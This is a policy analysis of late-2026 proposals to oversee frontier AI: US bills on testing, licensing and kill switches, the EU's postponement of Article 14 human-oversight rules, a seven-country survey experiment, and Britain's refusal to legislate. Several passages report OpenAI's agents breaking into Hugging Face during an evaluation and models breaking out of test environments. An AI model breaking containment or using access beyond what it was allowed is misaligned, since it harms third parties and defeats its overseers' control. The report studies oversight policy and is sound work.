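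Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act a day earlier, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Covering internal deployment makes a large difference because a company can use an unreleased model to write software, run experiments or design the next model. A license that applies only to release would not prevent any of that. It also would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during an evaluation. The SAFE AI Act might have prevented the break-in, depending on whether the government's tests came before that kind of evaluation or were themselves that kind of evaluation.

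The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, require a company to set and follow limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" of its models or on the inputs to their development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which makes this the closest any of the three bills comes to Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement. But CAISI would have discretion to set a loose limit or none.

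| Proposal | Who tests | Approval needed before release | When the government could block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | No | When it is dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom companies may pay | No | When a court accepts that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Yes | When it lacks approval |
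| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | No separate license, but it must meet federal standards | When the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous |

The SAFE AI Act would enforce its rules with civil penalties and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Liability could matter more than fines to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because damages grow with the harm.

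The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if the president signed the bill on the first day of the new Congress in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028. Some people in the field think recursive self-improvement could begin as early as the summer of 2027, a year before CAISI could limit it. The government would need time to hire evaluators and write standards for systems that few people outside the companies understand, but Congress could still shorten the wait for the largest developers or make some companies' existing safety frameworks binding in the meantime.

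### Narrower bills

Other members of Congress proposed parts of these systems separately. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers above a computing threshold would have to take part before releasing a model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill for testing models before deployment.

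A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). AIPI's off-switch item left open who would make that decision and who would carry it out. Under Lieu's bill, the government would decide and the company would shut down the model. In September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, announced his own kill switch bill. In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Republicans seem more comfortable with a power to stop a model in an emergency than with a power to approve every model in advance.

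### Government approval without a licensing law

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that a kind of federal licensing already exists. When OpenAI was ready to launch its GPT-5.6 models, it released them only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who those partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the models generally available. On July 8, Axios reported that the Trump administration had approved a broad launch.

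President Trump's June order had left testing voluntary and OpenAI could legally have refused, so this was not licensing in the strict sense. But a company may find it hard to refuse a government that buys its products and can make trouble for it in other ways. The MONITOR Act might change less for such a company than its critics suggest. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing.

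A statute could protect companies, because an informal system has no published standard for approval and no appeal, and an administration could use it to favor its friends. Supporters of licensing could put this argument to the 69% of respondents in Maryland's survey who found the warning about biased officials convincing. On the other hand, a law would make it harder for a future government to give up the power to block models, and would also cover companies that had never agreed to cooperate.

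### What turned general calls into bill text

Congress already had dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Several then began to give the government specific powers over the most advanced models. The sponsors' statements suggest that incidents and warnings from the industry had the most influence on this change.

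Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI took responsibility on July 21. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Warner introduced his testing bill on July 21 too, and the FRONTIER Act followed within two days. Both bills must have been largely written by then, so the incident can't have inspired them, though it probably helped them get attention.

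The incident's effect on later texts is easier to see. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded to the incident by asking for language on containing models in the FRONTIER Act. When Jacobs released the outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, she complained that companies wrote their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". In the same release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Beyer cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts".

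Many of those warnings came from the companies. By mid-September the heads of the major AI companies had called for slower development and urgent federal legislation, and employees had also asked for a slower pace. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff cited the industry's warnings as a reason to act and wrote that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". He also argued that a law should require every AI company to have independent monitors inside it, an idea the companies had suggested. Industry support presumably made the idea easier to propose, because opponents could no longer say that the leading companies considered it unworkable.

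Advocacy groups had asked for several of the bills' main features. On September 16 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that left states free to go further. The letter, published by ARI (2026), also asked for more examination of models before companies deployed them internally. The SAFE AI Act has most of this, although its testers are government employees. The revised FRONTIER Act has the federal floor and independent verification but not binding standards. The groups and the sponsors were responding to the same events, so the overlap doesn't prove that the letter influenced the bills.

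The sponsors' statements mention public opinion only in general terms. Jacobs said Americans were "rightly concerned" about AI, but she, Beyer and Maloy cited no polls when they announced the outline. Politicians have discussed voters more openly when writing about strategy. In essays on the 2028 election for the newsletter Transformer, Trahan argued that Democrats could not wait until then to deliver the guardrails voters were asking for, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, urged his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Both seem to regard AI as an issue that could hurt their party later, much as Arnold's theory of inattentive voters would predict.

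The election affected the timing of these proposals. Democrats had started preparing before they won. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described party members putting forward rival proposals, each hoping theirs would become the starting point. The SAFE AI Act outline came out 16 days after the vote, and the MONITOR Act a month after it. A bill released that late in a Congress has little time to pass, so its sponsors are mostly setting terms for the next one.

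### The case against federal control of releases

President Trump made the argument about China most bluntly in September, when he responded to the companies' call for a slowdown by describing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that only China was happy about and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, quote the post and argue that his position is unpopular as well as wrong. They cite a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but a voter who sees that risk could still think that letting China build the most powerful AI first would be worse.

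How much a federal review would help China depends on how long it takes and what it stops. If the government took a month to approve a release but the company could use the model internally in the meantime, the company's research would hardly slow down. The SAFE AI Act could reduce the American lead more, because its tests come before internal use and CAISI could limit the rate of improvement. Those provisions are also the most likely to help if the danger comes from an unreleased model.

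Others object that licensing would protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and evaluators over billions of dollars in sales that a new competitor doesn't have. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture" strategy, meaning that it wanted rules that would benefit itself. Verasight found that many Americans also suspect the industry's proposals are meant to favor established firms.

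But in another poll cited by Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. These beliefs are compatible, because a company can be right about a risk and still propose a remedy that suits it, which is roughly what critics said about Anthropic's draft. Capture is therefore a reason to look closely at who pays the testers and who sets the standards, but not obviously a reason to have no rules. Bills that cover only the largest developers also spare small ones much of the burden, at least until a small company builds a frontier model.

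Some of the sponsors share the worry about innovation. Obernolte said that Congress had to keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation", and his July bill relied on disclosure and audits rather than prior approval. The objection has some force against licensing in particular, because people blame regulators far more often for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one, which tends to make regulators cautious. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem but makes the government more dependent on noticing a danger in time.

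### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a Senate vote on the Kennedy, Hawley or Sanders bills.

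| Proposal | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Pending in a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Released by Trahan, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation, with no published text |
| Anthropic's draft | Never introduced; the company has promised changes |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, open to comment |

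The Senate draft lost momentum within a month. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce it the following week. A month later, Hashim and Irwin judged it a long way from a deal. They also reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing in the weeks after the election, before losing control of Congress.

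Like the Sanders and Casar bill, these bills will expire if they don't pass by early January. If sponsors try again, several committees could claim jurisdiction. In the House, Energy and Commerce handles most regulation of business, the Science Committee oversees the agency that houses CAISI, and Homeland Security would have a claim to Lieu's shutdown power. Beyer said the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were already working with the "committees of jurisdiction". The choice between embedded government evaluators, private verifiers and emergency orders could therefore depend partly on which committee writes the bill.

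Democratic control of Congress won't be enough to enact such a bill, because it would need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump could veto it. Of the three newest bills, only the SAFE AI Act has any Republican backing, from a single sponsor.

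## The European Union, Britain and a seven-country experiment

American institutions, such as the Senate's 60-vote threshold, could explain the gap between what Americans tell pollsters and what Congress enacts. A comparison with Europe helps test that explanation. The European Union wrote human control of AI into law in 2024, and Britain's government promised binding rules the same year. By December 2026 the EU had postponed its rule and Britain still had no AI bill, even though people in Britain and Germany seem to put more weight on AI safety than Americans do.

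### What people chose in seven countries

The evidence for that comparison comes from a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025 from opt-in panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set, they read a short description of the benefits and risks.

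The proposals varied in three ways:

- Their purpose was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

A proposal's purpose mattered most. People were about 12 points more likely to choose one that aimed at safety rather than innovation. They also preferred government to firms and international to national rules, each by about 3 points.

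The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, the safety proposal must have won about 61% of the time, or 65% among Americans. The American figure is still well below the 81% who put safety ahead of innovation in Quinnipiac's poll. Careless answers may explain some of the difference, since 39% of all respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the preference was only slightly stronger among those who passed.

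The table shows how many points each feature added to a proposal's chance of winning. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | No clear preference |
| South Africa | 14 | No clear preference | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
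| India | 3, within sampling error | No clear preference | 5 |
| China | 1, within sampling error | 10 | −4 |

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, yet they had the weakest preference for safety. They mainly wanted their government to make the rules. British respondents agreed almost as strongly but cared far more about the purpose of regulation. People in two countries can therefore support regulating AI almost equally and want quite different laws.

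People preferred government authority for policing and warfare but had no clear preference for the workplace, where many of the automated decisions that worry Americans take place. Left-right ideology made little difference to any of these choices.

Social position mattered more. People with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had a preference for safety that was 8.5 points weaker, and a preference for government authority that was 8.6 points stronger, than people with none of these. Most legislators, officials and lobbyists belong to the first group, which might help explain why policy lags behind public opinion. But Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison, and they did not specifically survey legislators.

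Respondents also rated every proposal from 1 to 7, and even proposals with the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of 4. The published estimates imply a rating of about 4.8 for the most popular design, international safety rules made by governments, and about 4.5 for the least popular, national rules made by technology firms to promote innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg take this as a sign that support for regulation is broad and doesn't depend on a specific design. Another reading is that people were approving of the word "regulation", since many would hardly call rules written by technology firms to promote innovation regulation, yet that design scored almost as well as government safety rules.

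The experiment did not test any oversight measure. No proposal mentioned a safety test, a license or an off switch, and respondents could not choose to have no regulation. The experiment presented innovation as a competing goal but did not tell respondents how much of it they would lose by choosing safety. All three topics were uses of AI, so the results don't show what people want done about frontier models.

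### What Article 14 requires

Lundgren and Tallberg consider the EU's AI Act close to the design that respondents liked best. Article 14 of the act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the human tendency to trust a machine's output too much
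- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Another article requires the business or public body using the system to assign human oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

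This is more specific than anything in the American polls on an off switch, because it defines what the switch must do and gives control of it to whoever is using the system. But like the emergency brake that Microsoft's Satya Nadella proposed, the switch can't stop the same model from running elsewhere.

Article 14 covers two groups of AI systems. The first, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, is stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The second is AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The article is therefore mostly about product safety and decisions that affect individuals. It gives people roughly the kind of control that Americans wanted in the Rutgers survey.

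The most capable general-purpose models come under a separate chapter, which took effect in August 2025. It requires developers to evaluate these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require a stop button. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model.

### How the EU postponed it

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package to simplify EU digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the EU's member governments gave final approval on June 29. The change took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

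| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, so companies lacked detailed guidance on how to comply. Many countries had also been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The regulation says that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much, and that the changes should not reduce protection.

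This argument has some merit. A company can't easily prove that its stop button is good enough if nobody has written the standard. Nevada's background checks had a similar problem. But governments and standards bodies caused much of this delay, and the people whom high-risk systems affect will bear the consequences. For at least 16 months longer than planned, a rejected job applicant in the EU will have no assurance under Article 14 that anyone could have overridden the software.

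Some systems may be exempt from the requirement for longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new deadline, it can generally keep selling the same model afterward without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This matters less for software that changes often, but it gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes.

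The European Union also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer qualifies as a safety component. AI in machinery will come under the EU's machinery law instead, with similar requirements due by August 2028.

The same package also tightened some rules. It banned AI systems intended to create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also banned systems that could foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. As in the US Congress's fight over state laws, measures to protect children and prevent sexual abuse had enough support to succeed while lawmakers were easing other rules.

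In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the act's main obligations. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause. A Commission spokesman initially ruled one out, but four months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The duties for general-purpose models, which the companies had also wanted to pause, started on time.

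### What Europeans think of the rules

European polls show clearer support for the general aim than for the act or its timetable. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, 84% of people in the EU agreed that AI in the workplace needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. That statement, like similar American survey items, contains little to disagree with. Few if any pollsters seem to have asked Europeans whether they wanted the high-risk rules postponed.

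In June 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Forsa interviewed 1,506 people in Germany by telephone for the German government. The survey asked whether AI should face legal requirements, and whether the planned EU rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) modeled how the answers were related and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's rules were adequate, and also on their politics.

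The political result differs from Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that ideology matters little. The German researchers used the party people intended to vote for, while the seven-country survey used views on economic questions, so the two studies may have measured different things. German voters might also judge a named EU law partly by their party's view of the EU, which would not be a factor with an invented proposal.

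Cremaschi and colleagues also found that knowing about the EU's rules depended mainly on how actively people looked for information about AI. People who never knew that Article 14 was due to start in August 2026 would not have noticed the delay, so it isn't evidence that Europeans had changed their minds. It also isn't clear that they would have opposed the delay, since officials presented it as a way to make the rules workable rather than as a choice of innovation over safety.

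### Britain's missing bill

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Of those surveyed, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier, and 88% said it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

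The second question resembles Verasight's question about blocking risky systems and has similar weaknesses, but it specifies a power that Parliament could create.

Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* noted at the time that the government was proposing binding measures but had not listed an AI bill. The next King's Speech, on May 13, 2026, still had no AI bill, according to IAPP's *King’s Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). The government instead put AI provisions into other bills, one of which would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled settings, according to DLA Piper's *UK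 The King’s Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026).

After Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister, he gave the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. In his October 12 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) called for machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge" and said the government would legislate "wherever necessary". But he also said that no single country could deal with the challenges of AI alone, which is the main argument against a British law. Days earlier, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) had described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

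Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the government did seek some new powers that month by adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Alex Sobel wanted to amend with a shutdown power. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose MPs come from three parties, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach. They include the lack of a legal right to access models, and weaknesses in safety evidence before release, incident reporting and the "power to stop". That power is roughly what 88% of the public had called important two years earlier.

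### Why ministers said no

On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. Days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for such testing to become the norm.

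Reynolds's main reason was that companies might withhold their best models from Britain if it passed a law. The most advanced systems come first from the United States and later from China, so Britain could end up with rules but no companies to apply them to. Officials also feared that the government's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. That access is valuable for testing what the models can do. The institute had recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

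In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. But most leading American developers still sell their models there, more than a year after the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Britain has less bargaining power because a company that left would lose a market of about 70 million people, compared with 450 million in the EU. The risk of companies withholding products also depends on what the law requires. A company is unlikely to leave a rich country just because it has to report incidents, but it might delay a British launch to avoid a long review.

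Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The dispute is partly about the institute's voluntary access. Officials think a law could put that access at risk, while the committee sees the lack of a legal right to it as a gap. Both have a point, because a company that can end its cooperation at any time has some influence over what the government dares to require.

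The October clause is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's position, because a company that would leave Britain to avoid compulsory testing might also object to unlimited inspections. Still, the government can consistently want ministers to have the power to test a model when they choose while rejecting a duty on every company to have its models tested.

*UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Reynolds said the government understood the demand for clear action on AI safety. Reynolds did not argue that the public opposed a law. Neither the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey nor the seven-country experiment asked Britons whether they would risk losing the newest models to get such action. Britons preferred international rules to national ones, which fits the claim that no country can act alone, but this preference was much weaker than their preference for safety.

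### Where each measure stalled

The British government dropped its promised AI legislation before there was a bill. It controls most of the House of Commons' time, so it could do this by leaving the legislation out of a speech. MPs never voted on it, and voters would have had to notice the absence of a bill. This was much less visible than Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

Bills in California and New York lost their audit requirements and bans on unsafe releases while legislators and governors were settling the wording. The EU's stop-button requirement, in Article 14, survived drafting and became law. It would have taken effect automatically if opponents had done nothing, so they faced a harder task than opponents in Britain. They needed the Commission, the European Parliament and the member governments to agree on a new law before August 2, and they won a postponement but not a repeal.

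The EU delayed its rules on hiring software and medical devices while keeping its duties for frontier models on schedule. The number of companies affected may explain this order better than public demand, which would probably have put the rules about decisions on people first. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and most of the American ones had already signed the EU's voluntary code for meeting those duties, although Meta refused. Article 14 applies to thousands of businesses across the economy, including manufacturers that governments are anxious to protect.
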